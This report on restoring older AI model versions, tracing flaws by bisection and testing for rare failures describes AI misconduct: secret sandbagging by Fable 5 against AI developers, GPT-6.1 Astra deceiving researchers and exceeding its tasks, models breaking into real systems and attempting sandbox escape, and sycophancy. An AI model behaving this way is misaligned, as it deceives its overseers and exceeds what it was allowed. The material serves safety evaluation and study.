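A developer who noticed worse code on 17 April would reasonably have blamed Opus 4.7, which was new that week, and might have switched back to Opus 4.6. The prompt would have made the older model worse by the same 3%. The developer's memory of Opus 4.6 as a good model could have been accurate, because it dated from before the prompt changed.

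The timing of the problems made them harder to diagnose. From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort setting and the memory bug were both active, and they affected different groups of users. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three problems was present. Anthropic says the overall effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline, which was at first difficult to distinguish from the usual complaints. The next section, on bisection, discusses how engineers separate causes that overlap or interact.

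During the investigation, Anthropic also had its models review the code containing the memory bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. A single bug that the engineers already knew about does not establish how much better Opus 4.7 is at reviewing code in general. But the result gives companies a reason to recheck an old version with newer tools before relying on it, because the tools used in an earlier review may have been unable to detect a fault.

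### GPT-4o's return after GPT-5

OpenAI restored GPT-4o a second time in August 2025, this time because many people hated its replacement, GPT-5, which was less likely to validate users and pushed back more against delusional thinking. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, records complaints that GPT-5 had lost the rapport users had with GPT-4o and could not follow the private language they had shared with it. Others objected to the quality of GPT-5's work. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about model releases, quotes someone who had used GPT-4o to critique fiction and found that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story.

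About a day after announcing the replacement, OpenAI said it would bring GPT-4o back, according to Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel*. It restored the model for paying users, while GPT-5 remained the default for everyone else.

These users knew the restored model and considered it good, but the safety evidence favored GPT-5. In October, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said that it also gave advice suited to specific conditions rather than only a general suggestion to call a crisis line. However, GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found it much improved in simulated crises, though it did less well when users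 described feeling addicted to chatbots.

Limiting GPT-4o to paying users reduced the number of people exposed to it, but probably not the number most at risk. Users who made the effort to return to it were presumably more attached to it than most. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not establish that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may also use a chatbot more. Either way, a company that restores a very agreeable model at the request of its most devoted users should expect some of those users to be vulnerable.

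Changing a model can upset users who depend on it and lose the company business. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and OpenAI set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That month Altman announced that a coming version would let people choose a personality closer to what they had liked about GPT-4o. He said the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems.

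### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld before launch

A company can also end up relying on an older version because it decides not to release the next one. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. Drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

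After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and similar faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. It was also far easier than a rollback, because the public had not yet started using the model.

GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that September, stayed in service. GPT-6.1 Astra's failed tests do not establish that GPT-6 Astra was free of the same faults. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at carrying out tasks without human help, and a model that can do more by itself has more opportunities to exceed its instructions. GPT-6 Astra might have the same tendencies but act on them less often. Someone could check by running the same tests on GPT-6 Astra and holding it to the same standard.

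### Sending single requests to an older model

Anthropic falls back on an older model many times a day for individual requests. Its Fable models run automatic classifiers on everything users ask. If a classifier flags a request, such as one for help building malware, a model from the older or less capable Opus line may answer instead, and Anthropic says the user can see when this happens. The company's developer guide names Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Fable 5. A developer can have the system retry a blocked request automatically, and the system labels the answer with the model that wrote it.

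Similarly, the newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may pass flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's help page. The classifiers for these models also scan files, web search results and the assistant's memory, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

Anthropic uses the older model because it is less capable. Help from Opus 4.8 with an attack on a computer network should be less dangerous than help from Fable 5, even if both models are equally willing to give it. This claim is much narrower than saying Opus 4.8 behaves well, and it is easier to check, because testers can measure how often each model writes a working exploit. The same results would not help a company choose a model to talk to people in distress. Anthropic blocks some flagged requests outright, including attempts to extract a model's reasoning, rather than passing them to the older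 model.

One part of this system resulted from a reversal. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard, described in the document Anthropic published with the model. If the model detected that someone was trying to develop an advanced language model, it could make its help less effective without telling them. Willison, citing the company's announcements, reported that after a public outcry in June 2026, Anthropic apologised and said such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. He welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting these requests altogether.

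Fallbacks can also make it hard to tell which model a test has measured. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score recorded under the name Fable 5 would have measured the older model. If Fable 5 later became the version to fall back on, its test record would need to show which answers it had written.

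### The cases side by side

Of all these cases, only the removal of Claude Code's length limits came with a published before-and-after test by the company itself.

| What changed | How the problem came to light | How long it took | Whether anyone tested what was restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's April 2025 update (HH) with the March version (GG) | Users complained; some testers had had doubts before launch | About three days to the new prompt and five to the end of the rollback | OpenAI published no test of GG, and had no sycophancy test in its launch process |
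| OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users after launching GPT-5 | Users protested at losing it | About a day to the announcement | Outside researchers compared the models two months later and found GPT-5 safer |
| Anthropic raised Claude Code's default reasoning effort again | Users complained | 34 days | Anthropic had compared the settings before lowering the default, and reported no new test |
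| Anthropic repaired Claude Code's memory bug | Users complained of forgetfulness | 15 days | Nothing was restored; engineers corrected the new code |
| Anthropic removed Claude Code's length limits | Users complained, and broader tests then found a 3% drop | 4 days | Yes, with and without the line, on two models |
| Anthropic replaced Fable 5's hidden safeguard with a visible fallback | Users objected after reading about it | Anthropic promised the change within the week | Anthropic's case for Opus 4.8 rests on its lower capability |
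| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own tests | Before any public release | Nothing was restored; GPT-6 Astra stayed in service |

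## Can the version in which a flaw first appeared be found by bisection?

When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it restored the previous version, which was also sycophantic. It could have searched the model's history for the version in which the sycophancy began and considered restoring the one before it. Programmers routinely run such searches using a method called bisection. Bisection can work on AI models too, but its assumptions are much less likely to hold for a model than for ordinary code.

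### How bisection works

Suppose a company has released 64 versions of a model since the last one it knows to be free of a certain flaw, and the newest has the flaw. Its engineers test version 32. If they find the flaw, it began in one of versions 1 to 32, and if they don't, it began in one of versions 33 to 64. Either way 32 candidates remain, and the engineers test the middle one. Each test halves the number of candidates, from 64 to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the search takes six tests. Doubling the number of versions adds one more test.

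Git, a program that stores every saved version of a project's code, has a command for bisection. In an example in its documentation, the first test leaves about 10,900 versions of the core of the Linux operating system, and narrowing those down to one takes roughly 14 more tests. According to the documentation, this calculation assumes that a single version introduced the fault, every version descended from it is bad, and all the others are good. The test also has to give the right answer every time. If one of these assumptions fails, the search can end on the wrong version with no sign of the error in the result.

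Sometimes engineers can't test a version, for example because the code does not compile. Git lets them skip it, but if the fault began in one of the skipped versions, Git can only list the versions where it might have begun. An AI company that had deleted some of its old weights would have the same problem.

### A flaw that shows in 2% of answers

A program that crashes on a certain input usually crashes every time. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a flawed version may answer a question well 49 times and badly once. If the flaw shows in 2% of answers, the chance that a flawed version gives *n* good answers in a row is 0.98ⁿ. This is about 5% when *n* is 150, so 150 samples give about a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once.

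This is enough for one test but not for a search. If all six tests fall on flawed versions, and each has a 5% risk of missing the flaw, the chance of at least one miss is 26%. To keep the total risk near 5%, each test can carry a risk of only about 0.8%, which requires about 240 samples. The whole search then needs about 1,440 samples, compared with more than 15,000 to test every version equally carefully. A company with only a few versions, like the five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, might as well test them all.

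If a test misses the flaw in a version, the engineers take that version for a good one and search only later versions, so they always blame an update that came after the one that introduced the flaw. If the company then restores the version just before the one they blamed, the restored version will also have the flaw.

The calculation also assumes that the flaw is equally common in every flawed version. If the flaw appeared in only 0.2% of an early version's answers, 240 samples would reveal it 38% of the time. The engineers would then probably find the update that made the flaw common instead of the one that introduced it. During an incident that may be all they need, but they should record the rate they could detect, so that nobody later assumes the flaw was absent from a version because the test didn't find it.

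Grading adds more errors. Companies often have another model judge the samples, and it may flag some good answers as failures. If it does this to 1% of them, 240 samples from a sound version will contain two or three apparent failures, so a single failure no longer proves that a version has the flaw. The engineers then have to distinguish a failure rate of about 3% from one of about 1%. That takes nearly 800 samples per version by the rule of thumb used earlier for canary releases, and still leaves a 20% chance of missing the difference.

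### Searching with doubtful results

Engineers can also design the search to allow for unreliable answers. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, 2016) analyses a method that gives every possible location a probability and updates these probabilities after each test, so a doubtful answer makes some locations less likely without ruling them out.

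For example, suppose each of eight versions is equally likely to have introduced the 2% flaw. The engineers take 50 samples from version 4 and see no bad answers. In plain bisection, they would then drop versions 1 to 4. But a flawed version gives 50 good answers in a row 36% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the flaw began in versions 1 to 4 falls only from 50% to 27%.

Version 5 is the best one to test next because it divides the remaining probability most evenly. If it gives a bad answer, the flaw began there or earlier, and the chance that it began in versions 1 to 4 rises to 59%. The engineers would therefore take more samples from those earlier versions, whereas with plain bisection they would already have blamed version 5.

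*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method that Google uses to find which code change broke a test. Some of Google's tests are "flaky", meaning they occasionally fail for no good reason, so the method allows for the possibility that no change caused the failure. It also gives a higher starting probability to changes in files closely connected to the failing test.

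Henderson and colleagues tested the system on 13,600 test failures, about 40% of which were flukes. When a change had caused the failure, the system identified that change about 97.5% of the time, compared with about 96.1% for plain bisection. The system's advantage was much larger for the flukes, which plain bisection often attributed to a change that hadn't caused them.

An AI company looking for a rare flaw would have to reverse Google's assumption that a pass is conclusive and a failure is doubtful. One clearly bad answer is close to conclusive, but a model with the flaw can still give a run of good answers. To check a result, Google reruns the test on the suspected version and the one before it, at least eight times each. If a flaky test fails by chance one time in ten, the chance of eight such failures in a row is one in 100 million. To be equally sure that a model version lacks a flaw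 that appears in 2% of answers, engineers would need about 910 good answers in a row.

A smaller check of this kind is still worth doing. The company will act on the version identified as the first with the flaw and on its predecessor, so it should take more samples from these two than from any others in the search.

### Flaws that come and go

Both forms of bisection assume that once a flaw appears, it stays. Researchers can check this assumption by saving checkpoints (copies of the weights) throughout a training run and testing each one. Several groups have done this for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

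In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. The two copies of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, behaved about equally well until step 8 of 40, after which the copy trained on insecure code got sharply worse. By step 8, it had already learned at least 93% of the coding task.

A sudden change like this suits bisection, because nearly every checkpoint is either clearly good or clearly bad. But the timing varied, with the last safe checkpoint ranging from step 8 to step 36 among the models that became misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in another with a different random seed. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs.

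Schreiber and Goldstein called a checkpoint safe if it did not differ significantly from the securely trained copy on 240 prompts, each answered three times. They then tested the checkpoints that passed on adversarial prompts, written to provoke bad behaviour. DeepSeek's did about as well as its securely trained copy, but Qwen3-235B's behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model. Engineers who relied on the ordinary prompts would have restored a Qwen3-235B checkpoint that already had the flaw.

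Misalignment can also disappear and return. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then risky advice again. Misalignment rose quickly in the first phase, and about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to reverse it. The second round of risky advice initially appeared to do little. The researchers then noticed that the sound answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, much of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

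If a model became misaligned, recovered, and then became misaligned again, bisection can find one onset and miss the other. If engineers first test a checkpoint from the aligned period, they will search only later checkpoints and correctly find where the misalignment returned. They may then assume that every earlier checkpoint is good, although many from before the recovery are misaligned.

Rao and colleagues also examined a possible shortcut. Earlier research had found that a model's weights abruptly change direction during training at about the time misalignment sets in. If this happened reliably, engineers could look for the change in direction without sampling any answers. Rao and colleagues found such a change at about step 200 of the first phase but none in the later phases, even though the model's behaviour changed there too.

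The rate of harmful behavior can rise and fall just as irregularly across released models. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises, then built a simulated exercise to compare versions. Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 22%, Opus 4.8 in 39% and Opus 5 in 31%. The rate was 82% for Mythos 5, a more capable model, and 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

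None of these models had a rate of zero, so the "first bad version" depends on where the company sets the limit. With a limit of 30%, the first bad Opus model in this group is Opus 4.8, but with a limit of 20% they are all bad and the search has to go further back. Anthropic cautions against ranking the models finely by these results, which depend on details of the automated auditor that ran the exercise.

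### Changes that do harm only together

Even with a perfect test and a flaw that persists once it appears, engineers can blame a single change for a flaw that took two. Suppose a company makes eight changes to a model, each producing a new version, and the flaw appears only when changes 3 and 6 are both present. Versions 1 to 5 are good and versions 6 to 8 are bad, so bisection leads to version 6. The engineers will naturally blame change 6, but change 3 was just as necessary. If they go back to version 5, the model keeps change 3, and the flaw may return when a later update includes something similar to change 6.

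*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) introduces delta debugging, a method that can handle such combinations. Zeller had found that a new release of GDB, a tool for finding bugs, no longer worked with one of his programs, and 178,000 lines of GDB's code had changed. Delta debugging ignores the order of the changes and tries different subsets of them.

In the example with eight changes, the programmer tests changes 1 to 4 without the rest, then 5 to 8 without the rest. Both tests pass, so the fault must depend on at least one change from each group. The programmer keeps changes 5 to 8 in place and searches the other four. The fault is absent with changes 1 and 2, but appears with 3 and 4, and then with 3 alone. Searching changes 5 to 8 the same way, with 1 to 4 in place, leads to change 6. This takes seven tests. If the fault needed all eight changes, the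 search would take 14. In GDB, Zeller's program found a single responsible change within a few hours.

An AI company has to train another model to test a new combination of training changes, whereas a programmer can build and test a new combination of code changes in minutes or hours. Anthropic could remove lines from Claude Code's prompt one by one because that required no training. OpenAI would have had to train several more versions of GPT-4o to learn which of the changes it had combined made the model sycophantic.

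Training also adds randomness that extra samples cannot remove. In the two runs of Qwen3-235B, the same data produced misalignment much sooner in one run than in the other. If a model trained without change 3 turns out well, the company may just have been lucky. To find out, it would have to train that combination several times.

### Comparing two versions without a test

Bisection requires a test for the flaw, so researchers must already know what to look for. In model diffing, they instead compare two versions to discover what changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens this to version control, which lets a programmer read the changed lines instead of the whole program. A crosscoder is a separate network that describes the internal activity of both models using one set of features. Researchers can then look for features that only one model has.

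In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how the behaviour of two models differed. An improved version of this simpler approach performed about as well as one based on internal features.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that each version assigns to possible next words in the same text. If an update makes an unwanted word ten times more likely but still rare, a few sampled answers will probably not contain it, but the change in probability can be measured directly. The researchers detected the effects of fine-tuning even in text unrelated to the behaviour it had changed. Comparing probabilities could greatly reduce the sampling needed to notice a rare flaw, although someone would still have to check whether a shift in probabilities leads to harmful answers.

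Diffing two versions could give engineers a list of suspicious changes, which they could then date by bisection. But like a canary release, it would miss a flaw that is equally strong in both versions.

Diffing can also show that a new flaw draws on features the earlier version already had. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after training on misaligned data and found that features associated with sarcasm, deception and manipulation had become stronger. By artificially strengthening individual features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal.

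According to the leading account of emergent misalignment, models acquire the features that make it possible when they first learn from large amounts of text, and later training only strengthens them. If that is right, bisection would correctly find the update in which the bad behaviour appeared, but the version before it would already contain those features.

### Tracing a flaw to its training data

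Once engineers know which update introduced a flaw, they can try to identify which of that update's training examples were responsible, using training-data attribution. Each example pushes the model's weights in some direction during training. The most common methods compare that direction with the one that would make the unwanted behaviour more likely, and treat examples for which the two agree as possible causes. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that this is difficult in large models because the effect of one example is spread so thinly over the weights that it is hard to distinguish from noise.

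Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested several attribution methods on a behaviour with a known cause. He trained a small model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving a bonus to some of its early answers that contained "QZXBT". The methods picked out the rewarded answers at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But when he ranked answers only by how strongly they had pushed the weights, ignoring the behaviour, the results were as good or better in two of three runs. The methods had identified the steps at which training changed the model, but not which answers within those steps had taught it the word.

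Removing the suspected examples and training again gives much better evidence. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal removed the rewarded answers, and the behaviour became 15 to 35 percentage points less common. Removing an equal number of random answers had no effect. Retraining a large commercial model would be expensive, and for some flaws there may be no small set of examples to remove. Nautiyal cites Blank and colleagues, who found sycophancy spread so widely through a preference dataset that they could not filter it out without losing much of the data.

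Different attribution methods can also point to different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the explanation they prefer. A company investigating its own failure has an obvious reason to do so.

OpenAI's models had a habit of mentioning goblins, which was easier to track because staff could count the words. After tracing the habit to the reward for the Nerdy personality, they counted mentions throughout training and found that these rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

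Even this habit would have been hard to date from usage figures alone. Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped in mid-March 2026 because OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, not because it had corrected the weights. To compare versions, engineers need to run them all with the same prompt and settings.

Anthropic had less success tracing what it calls biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on with a task. In the most serious of its four incidents, Mythos 5 kept insisting that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples of biased reasoning in reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it found no definitive cause. Bisection needs earlier versions to be good and later ones bad, but this tendency had generally declined from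 one model to the next, although Mythos 5 was a particularly severe case.

### What "good" means at the end of a search

A careful bisection can give strong evidence of which version introduced a particular flaw. However, someone may later mistake the versions it marked "good" for versions that are safe to restore. In Git's terms, "good" means only that a version does not show the behaviour under investigation. For example, if engineers search for the origin of a dosing error in English, a version marked "good" may still give wrong doses in Portuguese.

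Anthropic's results show that a version marked good for one flaw can be worse than its successor on another. Bisecting the Opus models for severely harmful actions, with 30% as the limit, would have marked Opus 4.7 good and Opus 4.8 bad. But Opus 4.7 tried to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it was supposed to work, in 48% of runs, compared with 35% for Opus 4.8.

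## How much does a clean record of tests and use prove?

A version that bisection marks "good" has passed a test for one known flaw. People who want to restore an older version usually make the broader claim that it passed its safety tests and then served users for months without serious trouble. How much that record proves depends on how many trials it contains, how closely they resemble the planned use, and whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

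### The rule of three

Suppose a version gives a dangerous answer in a fraction *p* of conversations, and testers check *n* conversations chosen at random. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

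Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 tests, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. On a service with a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean 300,000 dangerous answers daily.

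The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the company can't tell from these tests whether the version never fails or fails 100,000 times a day. It would need three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day. One failure in n tests would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

These volumes are realistic. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

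### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

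Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. By extending that trend, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

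Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a program that has not yet failed is likely to keep running. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a chance of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of running for a further time *t*. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. By the same formula, a model version with 10,000 clean conversations has an even chance of getting through the next 10,000. A service with a billion conversations a day handles that many in less than a second.

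Many faults are too rare for testers to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. A tester with one machine would almost certainly never see a particular fault of this kind, but customers running 5,000 machines would see it about once a year.

They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers have to run repaired software for a long time before they can trust it as much as they trusted the original. This supports rollback, because the old version has a record of tests and use that a hurriedly patched one lacks.

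An AI company can run thousands of copies of the same weights at once, so it can test on a scale that Butler and Finelli thought impractical. Littlewood and Strigini revisited their own earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that cheaper computing had already made very long simulated tests feasible for other software. They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, saying that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. But they said that as tests get longer, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test correctly recognises a failure.

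That is a serious difficulty for chat assistants, because nobody can read three billion answers and the company has to use another model as the judge. If the judge misses half of the dangerous answers, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. If it can't detect a certain kind of error, a larger test won't reveal those errors.

### Starting from a cautious belief

The rule of three leaves out everything an assessor knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini accept that an assessor with good reasons to trust the software should need fewer tests. But they object that for very low failure rates, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assessor's prior belief. In one of their examples, an assessor tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The assessor essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

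A developer's past success only modestly supports such a belief. If all of a company's last *n* products were sound, and the assessor had no earlier opinion, the chance that the next one is sound is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five sound products.

Conservative Bayesian inference partly answers this objection. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) traces the method to Bishop and colleagues. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. Many probability distributions will fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that least supports the claim that the system is reliable.

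For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a version gives a dangerous answer in at most one conversation in a million, and wants to claim a rate of at most one in 100,000. The least favourable distribution puts the 90% at exactly one in a million and the other 10% just above one in 100,000. If the rate is one in a million, the chance of 100,000 clean conversations is about 90%. If it is one in 100,000, the chance is about 37%. By Bayes' rule, 100,000 clean conversations raise confidence in the claim from 90% to

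0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 96%

The rule of three would require 300,000 clean conversations to support the same claim at 95% confidence, so the prior belief reduced the testing needed by about two thirds. If the assessor had started at 50% confidence, the same 100,000 conversations would have raised it to only 71%.

The method is sound, but someone still has to justify the 90%. For a simple control program, an engineer might be able to do that by analysing the design. Nobody can yet derive a language model's rate of dangerous answers from its weights, so the belief would have to come mostly from other tests. The assessor must not count those tests twice.

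### Arguing from past use

Safety standards for industrial equipment and cars allow "proven in use" arguments, in which a record of safe operation supports the case for using a system again. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) says that when conditions change, assessors tend to either accept such a record in full or discard it. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to give the record partial weight.

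Their example is a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to support the claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence in this claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot show whether summer is more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 summer ones.

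A restored model is in much the same position as the car. Its weights have not changed since it was last in service, but its users, their questions and the tools connected to it may have. The discount from 1,000 to 120 applies only to the example, but a model's record should be discounted somewhat too.

Past use can also build confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new type of aircraft, with about 1,000 test flights before certification and a fleet that might eventually make hundreds of millions. The test flights cannot support a claim about all the fleet's flights, but they may support one about a few aircraft over the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports a claim about a larger fleet over the next six. A company could widen the use of a restored model in the same way,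 although during an incident it will usually want to return everyone to the old version at once.

### When a clean record counts

A version that served a billion conversations a day for a month would have a record of 30 billion conversations. If the company knew of no failures, a careless use of the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in ten billion. For this to be valid, somebody would have had to notice every failure. If people notice and report only a fraction *d* of failures, the bound becomes

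p ≈ 3/(n × d)

Suppose users report one in every 1,000 dangerous answers. After a million conversations without a report, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the same bound as 1,000 tests with a reliable judge would give. If users never recognise a kind of failure, *d* is zero and the clean record is no evidence about it. The parents who received wrong doses in Portuguese had no reason to complain, and many people enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery.

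Reports of failures may also be too vague to use. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records from software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. Some records note only that the software made a mistake, not whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene when it should have. Salako and Muhammad found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show whether the user found the answer dull or dangerous.

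The record must also come from the kind of use the version is being certified for. If 1% of the pharmacy's customers write in Portuguese, a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains about 100 in that language. Even if all 10,000 are clean, the dangerous-answer rate in Portuguese could be as high as 3%. To get the same assurance for Portuguese as for its customers overall, the pharmacy needs 10,000 clean conversations in Portuguese.

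The conditions of use matter as well as the type of user. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers have no general way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. If a model answered safely when it could only produce text, there is still no record of what it does when it can also send emails or spend money.

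Finally, the trials should be independent, because ten thousand answers to the same question are good evidence about that question but very little about others.

### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A test result usually records only whether an answer was good or bad. This discards useful information, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may have been very close to answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a model comes to failing and uses that to predict failures in a much larger set of questions than it tests.

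For each question, they measure the probability that the model will give a specified harmful answer. They can often calculate this directly, since a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. They then track how the highest probability, p, grows as the number of questions increases. They find that −ln p tends to follow a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions is multiplied by a given amount.

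Suppose the most dangerous of every ten questions typically has a probability p of about one in 500 million of producing the harmful answer, so −ln p is about 20. For the most dangerous of every 1,000 questions, p is one in 22,000, so −ln p is about 10. Multiplying the number of questions by 100 has halved −ln p. If the trend continues, −ln p will be about 5 for the most dangerous of 100,000 questions, a probability of about 0.7%. A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

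Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 questions for each substance. They used the ten highest probabilities in a sample of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This figure was 86% for forecasts that were based on 900 questions and predicted the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a version look safer than it is. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

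They also forecast how a model would behave under 100,000 different system prompts, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Such forecasts could help a company that restores an old version and runs it with many customers' newer prompts, although a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in practice.

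Jones and colleagues checked the method's forecasts only for sets of questions up to 1,000 times larger than their samples. They also assumed that future questions would be of the same kind, but people trying to get harmful answers will change their questions when the first ones fail.

### Estimating rare failures directly

Later research focuses on measuring the probability of a harmful answer to a single question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from the same 1.6% to only 64%. Two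 versions of a model could likewise have identical scores on a quick test but different rates of rare failures.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination.

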